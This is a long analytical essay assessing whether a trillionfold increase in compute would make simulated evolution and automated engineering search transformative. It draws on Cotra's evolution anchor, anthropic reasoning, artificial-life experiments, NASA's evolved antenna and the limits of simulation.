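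Shulman and Bostrom concluded that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer capable of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. A year has about 3×10^7 seconds, so the total is roughly 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP. The 10^31 figure appears to be a mistake. Their least demanding model uses 1 FLOP per second per neuron, so running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time would take 10^34 FLOP per second. The corrected range for the total starts at about 3×10^41 FLOP. Cotra's figure is close to this, so it is near the low end of the plausible estimates.

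Cotra said that she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. Her estimate left out everything before true neurons evolved, as well as the compute needed to simulate DNA, which in very simple animals might exceed the compute needed to simulate the nervous system. She also knew of easy ways to improve on nature but deliberately did not subtract the compute they would save, hoping that the omissions would roughly cancel.

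### Closing a millionfold gap

The budget is a million times smaller than the anchor, so the developers have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo thought this might be possible because "Evolution is pretty dumb, after all". He listed several shortcuts but quantified only one.

One way to reduce the compute needed is to start with advanced creatures, such as large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually. Its proposer thought this could save at least one or two orders of magnitude. That roughly matches the simulated time saved, since skipping 90% of evolutionary history saves one order of magnitude and skipping 99% saves two. But larger brains take more compute to simulate, so the saving holds only if the population shrinks as the brains grow. Researchers would also have to program the starting creature, and in 2020 nobody knew how to program a simulated mouse.

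The next group of shortcuts gives the creatures "magic traits". Big brains could use none of their energy, and no skull or birth canal would limit the number of neurons. Creatures could come back to life after dying, or pass parts of their trained brains to their offspring. On Earth, a larger brain has to help an animal get enough extra food to support it at every step of its evolution, so removing that requirement might open paths that natural selection rarely took. This might save an order of magnitude of compute or more, but that is a guess, and simulating larger brains would still take FLOP.

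Inherited learning would spare each generation from relearning what its parents knew, which might make the test of each lifetime several times shorter. But creatures that are born knowing what they need are under less pressure to learn quickly. This is a drawback because Cotra takes this anchor seriously on the grounds that evolution may have had to find the ability to learn new skills from little experience.

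Higher mutation rates would produce new variants faster. Kokotajlo argued that the best rate for a species is probably higher than the best rate for an individual, since most mutations harm their carriers. But if harmful mutations arrive faster than selection can remove them, a lineage loses the abilities it already has. Because of this limit, the saving is probably no more than about one order of magnitude, and less if natural rates are already close to it. The developers could also stop pointless contests, such as those for larger antlers, and disturb a species that has stopped improving instead of waiting for the climate to change.

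Kokotajlo's last shortcut is to select directly for intelligence. The world could contain monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle, and some of the monoliths might teach English. He compares this with dog breeding, which changed wolves much faster than nature would have.

A standard formula from animal breeding gives a sense of how fast selective breeding could work. The change in a trait per generation equals the trait's heritability multiplied by how far the chosen parents are above average. If heritability is 50% and only the top 5% breed, the average rises by about one standard deviation per generation. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in volume over three million years, which is about 11 standard deviations in 150,000 generations. Selective breeding can therefore be something like ten thousand times faster.

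The apparent gain of four orders of magnitude from selective breeding would last only for a while, because breeders work mostly with variants that already exist in the population. When those run out, they have to wait for new mutations. Puzzles can also select for the wrong thing. Creatures may get better at opening food dispensers without getting better at anything else, much like the coding systems that improved their public scores but not their private ones.

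Kokotajlo's list omits a bigger opportunity, which is to simulate a smaller population. Cotra pointed out that wild populations are as large as their food and space allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search for intelligence needs. Reducing the population from 10^21 to 10^15 would close the gap by itself.

A rough calculation suggests that this would slow evolution much less than a millionfold. Suppose each letter of a genome has a one in 10^8 chance of a particular change at each birth. Then that change appears in 10^13 newborns per generation in the large population and 10^7 in the small one, so every single-letter change occurs many times in both. The large population has a real advantage only when an improvement needs several changes at once and none of them helps alone. If it needs two changes, the combination appears in the first generation of the large population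 and after about ten generations in the small one. If it needs three, it takes about a thousand generations in the large population and a billion in the small one.

Human history also suggests that huge populations aren't necessary, at least late in the process. According to Shulman and Bostrom, fewer than 10 million people were alive at any time before agriculture. They also describe waste in evolution that a designer could avoid. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it uses much of its selection power on contests between parasites and immune systems. In very dangerous environments, animals die too young to benefit from learning.

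Reducing the compute by six orders of magnitude seems attainable. The savings overlap, because a smaller population supplies fewer of the new mutations that fast breeding needs, and nobody has tested them together at any scale. Shulman and Bostrom thought the total savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and found no good basis for choosing. If replaying evolution takes as much compute as their highest estimate, the developers would need to save sixteen orders of magnitude.

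Even if a shortcut works, evolution may be a poor use of the money. As with Amp, each trial provides little information, whereas gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, calculates a correction for every parameter. For this reason, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn would reduce the anchor's weight in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3% (reported in Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*). The developers could combine the two methods, using evolution to design brains and learning rules and gradient descent for the learning within each lifetime.

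### Starting from a chimpanzee

In a later exchange, Kokotajlo asked how many chimpanzees a breeding program would have to kill to produce another species as intelligent as humans. He argued that if the answer is less than a trillion, simulated evolution would work, provided it starts with something about as smart as a chimpanzee.

The trillion lives fit his compute budget quite well. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so at Cotra's rate it does roughly 3×10^14 FLOP per second. Ten years of life is about 3×10^8 seconds. Simulating a trillion such lives would take 10^12 × 3×10^14 × 3×10^8, or about 9×10^34 FLOP, not counting the simulation of their surroundings.

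Evolution seems to have produced human intelligence from our common ancestor with chimpanzees in fewer than a trillion individuals. The two lineages separated about six million years ago. With a new generation every 20 years and an average population of 100,000, that makes 3×10^10 individuals. With an average population of a million, it makes 3×10^11. Deliberately selecting for intelligence would presumably require fewer.

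The weak point is that the proposal starts with a chimpanzee's intelligence. A critic replied that this assumes most of the work is already done, and that developers who had got that far would hardly need to rerun evolution. Kokotajlo had suggested that OmegaStar might count as a starting point, since it would probably seem smarter than a chimpanzee to people who talked with it. The critic answered that GPT-3 would plausibly pass that test too, because chimpanzees can't talk.

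Kokotajlo agreed that an easy path from chimpanzees to people wouldn't show that there is one from GPT-3. He still held the weaker view that the more ways a system seems smarter than a chimpanzee, the more plausible it is that the remaining distance to human intelligence is short. This is fair, but it gives little support to this program. A chimpanzee can live independently, climb, raise young and follow the politics of its group, and evolution built human intelligence on top of those abilities. A language model has very different strengths, and mutation and selection might have nothing comparable to build on.

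Simulating a trillion lives also raises a moral problem. If simulated animals with brains like a chimpanzee's can suffer, a program that breeds and discards them would cause enormous suffering before it produced anything useful. A reader's comment on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* noted that the characters in Egan's story hardly understand how much suffering they have caused.

### The cost of a world

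Developers rerunning evolution would have to simulate an environment as well as brains, but Cotra's anchor counts only the brains. Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's work that Ahuja and Schmidt summarize, lists three further things a rerun would need: a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution explored, and a way to connect the two through bodies that sense and act. She thought the environment could take up a large share of the total computation but did not estimate how much.

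Ahuja and Schmidt collected figures from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, Ege Erdil and a blogger called meanderingmoose, and added their own.

| Estimate | What it covers | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere | Simulated surroundings, in addition to Cotra's 10^41 | 5×10^27 to at least 4×10^29 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | All computation on Earth, from the Sun's energy and the efficiency of bodies or brains | 2×10^40 to 6×10^40 |
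| Erdil | The same, at the highest efficiency physics allows | 10^45 |
| meanderingmoose | Every molecule on Earth | 10^60 |

Sempere's additions are too small to matter even to Kokotajlo's budget, while the molecular simulation is infeasible. The figures differ so much because some concern what happened on Earth and others concern what a developer would have to simulate to get a similar result. Ahuja and Schmidt, who draw this distinction, spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve before giving up.

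The two middle rows use an energy argument. Energy supply limits how much computation physical processes can do, so the sunlight reaching Earth sets a ceiling. Erdil converted energy to computation at the theoretical limit, while Ahuja and Schmidt used the much lower efficiency of a human brain or body. Their upper bound of 2×10^40 would reduce Cotra's anchor slightly.

That bound doesn't look safe. Earth intercepts about 1.7×10^17 watts of sunlight, or 5×10^33 joules in a billion years. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, the sunlight could power nearly 3×10^47 FLOP, ten million times that bound, so a ceiling based on all the sunlight is too high to be informative.

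A more useful comparison is between the compute needed for each creature's surroundings and the compute needed for its brain. A modern games console performs about 10^13 FLOP per second. Using that much compute to simulate each creature's surroundings would add 1% to the compute for a human-sized brain, but for a nematode it would be a billion times the compute for the brain. A simulated history that consists mostly of worms therefore has to use extremely crude surroundings, which is another reason to begin with larger animals. Creatures that live close together can share one simulated landscape.

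Developers could avoid simulation by putting evolved brains into robots. Shulman and Bostrom reject this because evolution would then happen in real time, and important stages might take millions of years.

### Whether simplified physics is rich enough

An environment that takes little compute to simulate is useful only if intelligence can evolve in it. A skeptic might argue that more intelligence would stop being an advantage once the creatures had solved the problems that follow from the simulation's rules. Real animals, on this view, never ran out of unexpected problems, because real chemistry, weather and terrain contain far more than any designer would think to include.

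Shulman and Bostrom find it implausible that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one that most resembles nature. Besides intelligence, selection on Earth favored traits a designer may not want, such as fast instincts and excellent vision. An artificial world could instead reward abstract reasoning and present tests that gradually get harder. Testing an animal's competence well might also take far less computation than simulating its whole natural life.

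Their reply rebuts the demand for molecular detail, but the designer still has the hard job of thinking of tests, and tests that people can think of may produce creatures that are good only at tests. The most promising source of further problems is other creatures, which get better at competing, deceiving and cooperating as they evolve. Most of the world's complexity then comes from the creatures' brains, which the developers have to simulate anyway.

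Evolved creatures also exploit errors in the simulated physics. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated animals made of blocks that learned to walk and swim, but some used errors in his simulator to move without doing either properly. More accurate physics would reduce such errors, and a trillion times more compute would help to run it. But a long search would probably find any errors that remained, just as it would find flaws in scoring rules.

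### Whether evolution on Earth was lucky

The anchor also assumes that a second run would succeed. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, it can't be extremely hard to produce, and engineers should manage it too. Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss a flaw in this argument. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere, because the planets where it failed have nobody to notice.

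Two hypotheses differ on how easily human-level intelligence evolves. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life produce them. Under "Hard Intelligence", only one living planet in 10^1000 does. People on Earth would see the same evolutionary history under either hypothesis, but developers trying to evolve intelligence in a simulation would get different results. Under Hard Intelligence, they would have to simulate an enormous number of planets to succeed.

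How much evidence our existence provides about these hypotheses depends on an unresolved philosophical dispute. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms and don't yet know its number.

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times more likely than tails, because with tails only 1% of people would be there.
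- The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favors hypotheses with more observers. Tails starts out 100 times more likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, and the two come out equal.

Under SIA, the problem for evolution almost disappears. Non-hard Intelligence predicts about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, which outweighs practically any evidence for Hard Intelligence. Complications, such as why our galaxy looks empty if intelligence is common, don't change this result. The conclusion is suspiciously strong, though. By the same rule, anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this and don't rely on SIA alone.

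Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), estimates of how hard intelligence is to evolve depend on evidence that our existence did not guarantee. Our ancestors had to develop every ability that human intelligence requires, but other lineages did not need to. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability isn't very hard to evolve.

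The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive rivals about where they have hidden food. In one experiment, an untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable in intelligence to the nonhuman great apes. So evolving a clever animal from a worm probably doesn't require extraordinary luck.

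This evidence is weakest for the earliest and latest steps in the evolution of intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and evolving those neurons, or some obscure mechanism inside them, might have taken unusual luck. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins that already existed in a shared ancestor. Human-level intelligence appeared only once, perhaps because it is hard to evolve, or because the first species to reach it takes over the planet and leaves no room for a second. The octopus's brain might also be a dead end, as chess programs were for AI. Those programs beat every human player, but their methods are of little use for anything else.

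The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is further evidence of how difficult that evolution was. Suppose it required n "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within time t is then proportional to t^n, so most planets that succeed do so late. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so the share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth is about (4.5/5.6)^n. That share is a little over 20% for seven steps, in line with the 21% that the economist Robin Hanson calculated, and less than one in a billion for a hundred steps. Earth's history is therefore consistent with a few hard steps but not with hundreds.

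The same model predicts that hard steps are typically hundreds of millions of years apart. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from chimpanzees. This supports Kokotajlo's breeding argument but does not settle it, because the model does not limit how improbable each step was, and a single step could be improbable enough that breeding a trillion chimpanzees would fail to reproduce it.

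The difficulty of simulating the evolution of intelligence depends on which step required luck. If it was the origin of life or the chemistry of cells, developers can avoid the problem by starting with creatures that already have neurons. If it was the neurons, they can avoid it only if artificial neurons work as well as biological ones. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil's correction for this selection effect adds up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10^47 FLOP. Developers would then have to reduce the compute required by twelve orders of magnitude instead of six.

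### What artificial evolution has produced

People have run small virtual worlds of this kind since about 1990, when the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra. Its creatures were short computer programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions, and copying errors produced new variants. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which reproduced by running their neighbors' copying code. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, all without anyone designing them to. But the programs mostly became shorter and faster at copying themselves, and eventually the runs stopped producing fundamentally new kinds of behavior.

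Avida, a successor from the 1990s, gave its programs tasks besides reproducing. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs with extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest. This clearly supports the case for Shulman and Bostrom's smooth series of tests. It also shows how much depends on the person who designs the rewards. A program that could already perform every rewarded operation could earn no further rewards.

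POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. Some walkers solved courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not, because they had learned useful skills elsewhere. A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Assuming a generous 10^10 FLOP per second per core, this is about 2×10^18 FLOP, roughly seventeen orders of magnitude less than Kokotajlo's budget.

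POET's courses could vary only in a few ways, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps. In 2020 its creators measured progress by counting the new courses that the system both invented and solved, and the count leveled off. When they gave it a much more flexible way to generate landscapes, the count was still rising at the end of the runs, so the larger space of problems had postponed the limit. But all the problems still involved walking over uneven ground, and nobody would expect language to evolve there.

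In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a simulation with random strings of code, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran them and separated them. Self-copying programs appeared in about 40% of runs, although nobody had written one or set any goal. This suggests that evolution may start easily in a suitable artificial world. It is little evidence about the later stages, because Tierra already had self-copying programs at the start.

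Also in 2024, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at MIT, Sakana AI and other institutions automated the search for interesting worlds. They used neural networks trained on images and text to evaluate videos of simulations, and searched for rules that kept producing patterns the networks rated as new. This replaces a human designer's work with compute, which Kokotajlo's developers would have in abundance. But the search can reward only the kinds of novelty the networks can detect, and a pattern that looks new may be no more intelligent than earlier ones.

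In January 2026, Kumar and colleagues had a language model write programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs try to crash one another. Each new program had to beat all its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs performed better against human-written opponents they had not faced before, so competition produced a general skill. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, apparently because the runs converged on the same good strategy.

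None of these experiments used anything close to the compute of a modern language model, so they can't show what 10^35 FLOP would do. They suggest that a run stops producing novelty when its world has no more rewards to find, often long before the compute runs out. A trillion times more compute would let developers try a huge number of worlds, but they would still need a way to recognize, early and with little compute, which ones were leading toward intelligence.

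## Engineering by simulation and automated search

Kokotajlo's fourth program, Skunkworks, automates much of engineering design. People choose the type of object, the simulator and the scoring rule. A computer then generates designs, simulates their performance, scores the results, varies the best designs and repeats the process. Deciding what to reward is usually easier here than in simulated evolution, because engineers know what they want from an antenna or an engine before they start, while nobody can yet describe the creature that simulated evolution should produce.

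### NASA's evolved antenna

Kokotajlo's example is an antenna that flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, launched on March 22, 2006. The mission used three satellites, each about half a meter across, to study how solar activity affects Earth's magnetic field. Its managers had hired a contractor to design an antenna by conventional methods. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) write in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* that their group was lucky to be working on the same problem in parallel, because this allowed a direct comparison.

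Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how the search worked. Each candidate was a set of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". The computer followed the instructions to build one arm of the antenna, made three more copies of the arm, and simulated the result. Its score was the product of three numbers, with lower scores being better:

- Reflection. Some of the signal bounces back instead of leaving the antenna. The limit for transmitting corresponds to losing about 0.8% of the power this way. The scoring rule penalized designs heavily above the limit and lightly just below it. It gave no credit for going much lower, so the search did not waste effort on an improvement nobody needed.
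- Gain error. Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction, compared with an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. This number measured how far the design fell short of its targets.
- Weak directions. This was a scaled count of the directions in which gain was below the minimum.

The first evolved antenna met the requirements, but NASA changed the satellites' orbit while the antenna was going through flight tests. The new orbit also required some signal straight up, where a design with four identical arms produces none. The engineers switched to a single arm, ruled out branching wires because they had been hard to make precisely enough, and replaced the third number with a measure of how evenly the antenna radiated around the satellite. They had a new prototype within a month.

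Each satellite carried two antennas, so the group measured pairs on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. Designing and building the evolved antenna took about three person-months, compared with about five for the conventional one.

Kokotajlo called the evolved antennas "massively more efficient", which fits these numbers. But *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, an earlier account of the first designs, describes them as "comparable" to the contractor's. At least part of the mock-up comparison also used a different evolved design from the one that flew. The safest conclusion is that the search produced an antenna at least as good as a professional's, and much better when two were used together on one satellite. The search saved a modest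 two person-months, and the group had the advantage of reusing methods from its earlier work on evolving robots.

Antennas are also an unusually favorable case. Physicists have known the equations of electromagnetism for more than a century, the antenna is a bent piece of wire, and a simulation is fast enough to repeat many thousands of times. Even so, simulating the whole satellite, which was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, required so much compute that designers typically replaced it with a flat metal surface. More compute would make that simplification unnecessary.

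### What a million times more compute buys

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo imagines rocket engineers running simulations with a million times more compute each. The computer generates 1,000 variations of each design and repeats this for 1,000 generations. The total increase is

10^6 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^12.

A company in the Compute Fairy's world could therefore complete the whole search in the time that a single simulation takes today, if the work splits well across processors. Suppose an ordinary engineering simulation takes about a day on a computer running at 10^13 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^18 FLOP in total. The search would then take 10^30 FLOP, and a budget of 10^35 FLOP would be enough for 100,000 such searches. If each simulation were instead as large as one of the largest now possible, which takes 28 hours on a machine running at 10^18 FLOP per second, a single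 search would use up the budget.

A millionfold increase in compute per simulation improves accuracy by much less than a factor of a million. In a simulation that divides space into a grid of cells, halving the width of the cells in each direction requires eight times as many cells. The time steps usually also have to be half as long, so the simulation needs 16 times as much compute. Compute therefore grows as the fourth power of resolution, and a million times more compute makes the cells only about 32 times narrower.

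For turbulence, the compute needed to resolve the smallest eddies instead grows as the cube of the Reynolds number. This number measures how turbulent a flow tends to be, and equals the flow's speed times the object's size, divided by the fluid's viscosity. As it rises, the smallest eddies shrink relative to the object by a factor proportional to the Reynolds number to the power 3/4. The simulation needs steps finer by that factor in each of three spatial dimensions and in time, and multiplying the four factors gives the cube.

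Accurate quantum chemistry is even more computationally demanding. The method chemists usually treat as the standard of accuracy for molecules needs compute that grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size.

| What improves | How cost grows | With 10^6 times the compute | With 10^12 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of time simulated | In proportion | 1,000,000 times longer | 10^12 times longer |
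| Reynolds number, with every eddy resolved | Third power | 100 times higher | 10,000 times higher |
| Fineness of a grid, with matching time steps | Fourth power | 32 times finer | 1,000 times finer |
| Size of a molecule, treated accurately | Seventh power | 7 times larger | 52 times larger |

These gains can still matter a great deal. In 2016, researchers in Stockholm resolved every eddy in the flow around a thin slice of wing at a Reynolds number of 400,000. The Reynolds number for an airliner's wing at cruising speed is about a hundred times higher. A millionfold increase in compute would let engineers simulate a slice of wing under those conditions without relying on approximate formulas for turbulence. In quantum chemistry, the same increase would take them from a molecule of 20 atoms to one of about 140, still far short of the thousands in a typical protein.

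Kokotajlo's equal split between accuracy and searching is probably not the best one. For many simulators, engineers can calculate how changing each dimension of the design would affect its score, using about as much compute in total as one additional simulation. They can then use the results to improve the design, as gradient descent improves a neural network, instead of trying a thousand random changes. Random changes are most useful when the search has to consider different kinds of shapes, as when the ST5 engineers did not know how many bends the wire should have. A sensible program would search broadly with rough simulations and save the accurate ones for the last few candidates.

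### Measured returns

Weather forecasting has already had almost exactly the increase in compute that Kokotajlo imagines. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), the computing power that the US weather agency NOAA used for forecasting grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. From 1972 to 2017, the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a reduction in error of about a third of a degree.

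Better three-day forecasts are very valuable to farmers, airlines and electricity companies, but they took decades of exponential growth in compute. The same trend can't continue through another trillionfold increase, because reducing the error by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase would remove four degrees from an error of three. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by a constant percentage, and it matches the data almost as well. On that curve, a million times more compute would reduce the error from 3.0 to about 1.8 degrees, and a trillion times more would reduce it to about 1.1.

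Even these figures may overstate the contribution of compute, because forecasters also gained satellites and better ways to combine observations during the same decades. Thompson and colleagues reply that weather agencies test the effect of compute directly, by letting a calculation run for longer than a real forecast would allow and checking whether the result improves. Such tests show that compute helps, but not that it accounts for the whole trend.

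The researchers' other examples vary in quality. At the oil company BP, each tenfold increase in compute went with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of exploratory offshore wells, after the researchers adjusted for oil getting harder to find. Three such increases would take a company from never finding oil to more than 100% success, so the figure can't be extrapolated. The researchers had meant to study four companies, but dropped the other three because the data were too sparse or unreliable.

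The oil industry's history is more instructive than this regression. In the late 1970s, geologists lacked the computing power to solve the full equations for how seismic waves travel through rock, so they pieced together the underground structure from flat slices. Computers made three-dimensional models practical by 1982. Wells drilled with such models succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 30% to 35% without them. More compute sometimes helps by making a better method practical, and a smooth curve fitted to earlier results would not predict the improvement. Kokotajlo's program would benefit from any methods that become practical within a millionfold increase in compute, and the wing example suggests that some would.

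### Whether experiments are the tighter limit

An aerospace engineer who commented on Kokotajlo's post objected that a lack of experimental data limits the fidelity of simulations more than a lack of compute does. To simulate an engine, engineers need to know how fast the fuel burns at each pressure, how rough the metal is after printing, and how much an alloy stretches after a thousand hours of heat, all of which they measure by testing real materials. If one of these values is 10% wrong, using more compute to run the simulation on a finer grid won't correct the error.

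The same is true of weather. Thompson and colleagues list the instruments behind a modern forecast, including more than 10,000 ground stations, 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft and about 230 satellites. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, and extra compute would not provide more measurements to reduce them.

Automated search makes the problem worse. Suppose a million designs are equally good and the simulator's score for each is off by a random, normally distributed amount. The design that looks best will be overrated by almost five standard deviations. Errors too small to matter when an engineer compares ten designs can determine the result of a search through a million. The ST5 engineers ran into a mild version of this when they found that branching antennas were hard to build as precisely as the simulation assumed.

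Kokotajlo's sketch partly addresses this by having a copy of OmegaStar do the designing and simulated testing more intelligently. A clever designer would waste fewer trials and might avoid designs that depend on a doubtful assumption, but it would still need to know how the alloy behaves.

A more direct answer is that compute can replace some experiments. Quantum mechanics determines how fast a fuel burns and how an alloy stretches, so in principle engineers could calculate these instead of measuring them. This is hard because a crack in a turbine blade involves far more atoms than anyone could simulate accurately, even with a trillion times more compute (see the last row of the table). Chemists have faster approximate methods, but they have to check them against experiments, so the original difficulty remains.

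The objection therefore probably holds for engines and alloys, but it matters much less for antennas, optics and airflow, whose governing equations are known and need few measured constants.

### AlphaFold and learned simulators

Kokotajlo cited AlphaFold 2 as a reason to think Skunkworks might help design nanomachines, which are machines built from individual molecules. AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

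But AlphaFold 2 predicts structures with a neural network instead of simulating folding. The network learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which experimenters had worked out over five decades, and from the genetic sequences of related proteins. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores and used less than 10^22 FLOP, at most a few percent of GPT-3's training compute. The scarce resource was the experimental data. Thompson and colleagues report that each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 6.7 more points in this contest. But they found usable compute figures in only five of about 200 papers, and the best systems also used better methods, so the data are too limited to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods.

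Another approach to protein folding is to simulate the physics. In 2011, a team at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate every atom of twelve small proteins as they folded. The simulations covered up to about a millisecond, which was enough because the team had chosen proteins that fold unusually fast. The compute required grows in proportion to the time simulated, so a million times more compute would extend a millisecond to about 17 minutes, long enough for many ordinary proteins. In Kokotajlo's world, researchers might have solved much of the folding problem without a large archive of structures, if their formulas for the forces between atoms were accurate enough. In the real world, systems that learned from the archive did so first, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

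Since the period that Thompson and colleagues studied, weather forecasting has also adopted surrogate models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the results of a slow physics calculation. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) trained on 39 years of global weather data reconstructed by combining observations with a physical model. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and was more accurate than the leading European physics model on about 90% of the measures its developers compared. The European forecasting center began running its own learned model alongside the physics model in February 2025.

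If a surrogate can evaluate a design in a second instead of a day, engineers can search through a million designs with the computers they already have. However, a surrogate is reliable only for cases similar to its training data, and a search moves toward unusual designs. Engineers therefore have to check promising candidates with the full simulator and add the results to the training data. With a trillion times more compute, they could run an enormous number of accurate simulations to train surrogates, which may be a better use of the compute than simulating every candidate in full.

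### From predicted designs to working ones

Predicting that a design will work is much easier than building it and finding out. In 2023, for example, DeepMind's GNoME project used neural networks and approximate quantum calculations to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 appeared stable enough to make. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. A stable crystal becomes a useful material only if somebody can make it in quantity and it does something better than what is already on the market.

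The novelty of materials produced with automated laboratories and generative models has also been disputed. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalyzed the measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with requested properties. One of its designs was made in a laboratory, and its stiffness was within 20% of the target. A later analysis argued that chemists had described the compound in 1972 and that MatterGen's training data already contained it.

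Results are better for machines. In 2024, the company LEAP 71 test-fired a small rocket engine that its software had designed, and it worked on the first attempt. The software applies engineering rules that people wrote into it, so this was more a success for automated design than for blind search. The test shows that a computer-generated engine can survive being fired, but a short firing does not establish that the engine is cheaper, lighter or more durable than a conventional one.

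Medicine has the slowest tests. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. The company reported the results of a 71-patient trial in 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety. Larger trials will take years, even if computers can design new molecules quickly.

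Investors and governments now seem to agree that computing alone is not enough. Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025, is building automated laboratories so that its AI systems can learn from new experiments. In November 2025, a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with AI systems and robotic laboratories. Both projects spend money on producing measurements, which suggests that their backers take the aerospace engineer's objection seriously, but neither has yet shown that the approach works at scale.

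### Whether better designs could transform an economy

It is debatable whether Skunkworks is AI. The ST5 search came out of a branch of AI research, but it involved no learning, and few people would call the antenna program intelligent. If OmegaStar did the designing, Skunkworks would clearly be AI, but most of the credit would belong to OmegaStar. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so an unintelligent search could count if it changed the world enough. But we would learn little from it about when machines will do the work of scientists, because it needs scientists to write its simulator and scoring rule.

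The larger doubt is whether this program would have a big effect. Kokotajlo asked why it would be a big deal and answered, "I'm not sure it would be." He justified including it by listing technologies it might bring closer. nostalgebraist complained that the sketches describe inputs without outputs, a complaint that applies especially to this one.

Designing a product is only part of making it. People also have to build and test prototypes, obtain approval and set up a factory. If design takes a fifth of the time between an idea and a finished product, making it instantaneous shortens the whole process by a fifth. On Cotra's measure, a transformed economy doubles every two and a half years, so in that time it has to produce as many new factories, vehicles and power stations as it already has. Better engines and batteries would make people richer, but would not by themselves remove the limits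 on how fast people can build.

A design could have that effect if it were for something that builds other things. General-purpose robots are one candidate, although their software is arguably a bigger problem than their hardware. Nanomachines are a more dramatic candidate. Living cells already use proteins to copy themselves from cheap raw materials, sometimes in less than an hour, so physics allows fast self-reproducing machinery. People can also design proteins that do not exist in nature, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Machinery that could reproduce as quickly as cells do and make useful goods would plausibly cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

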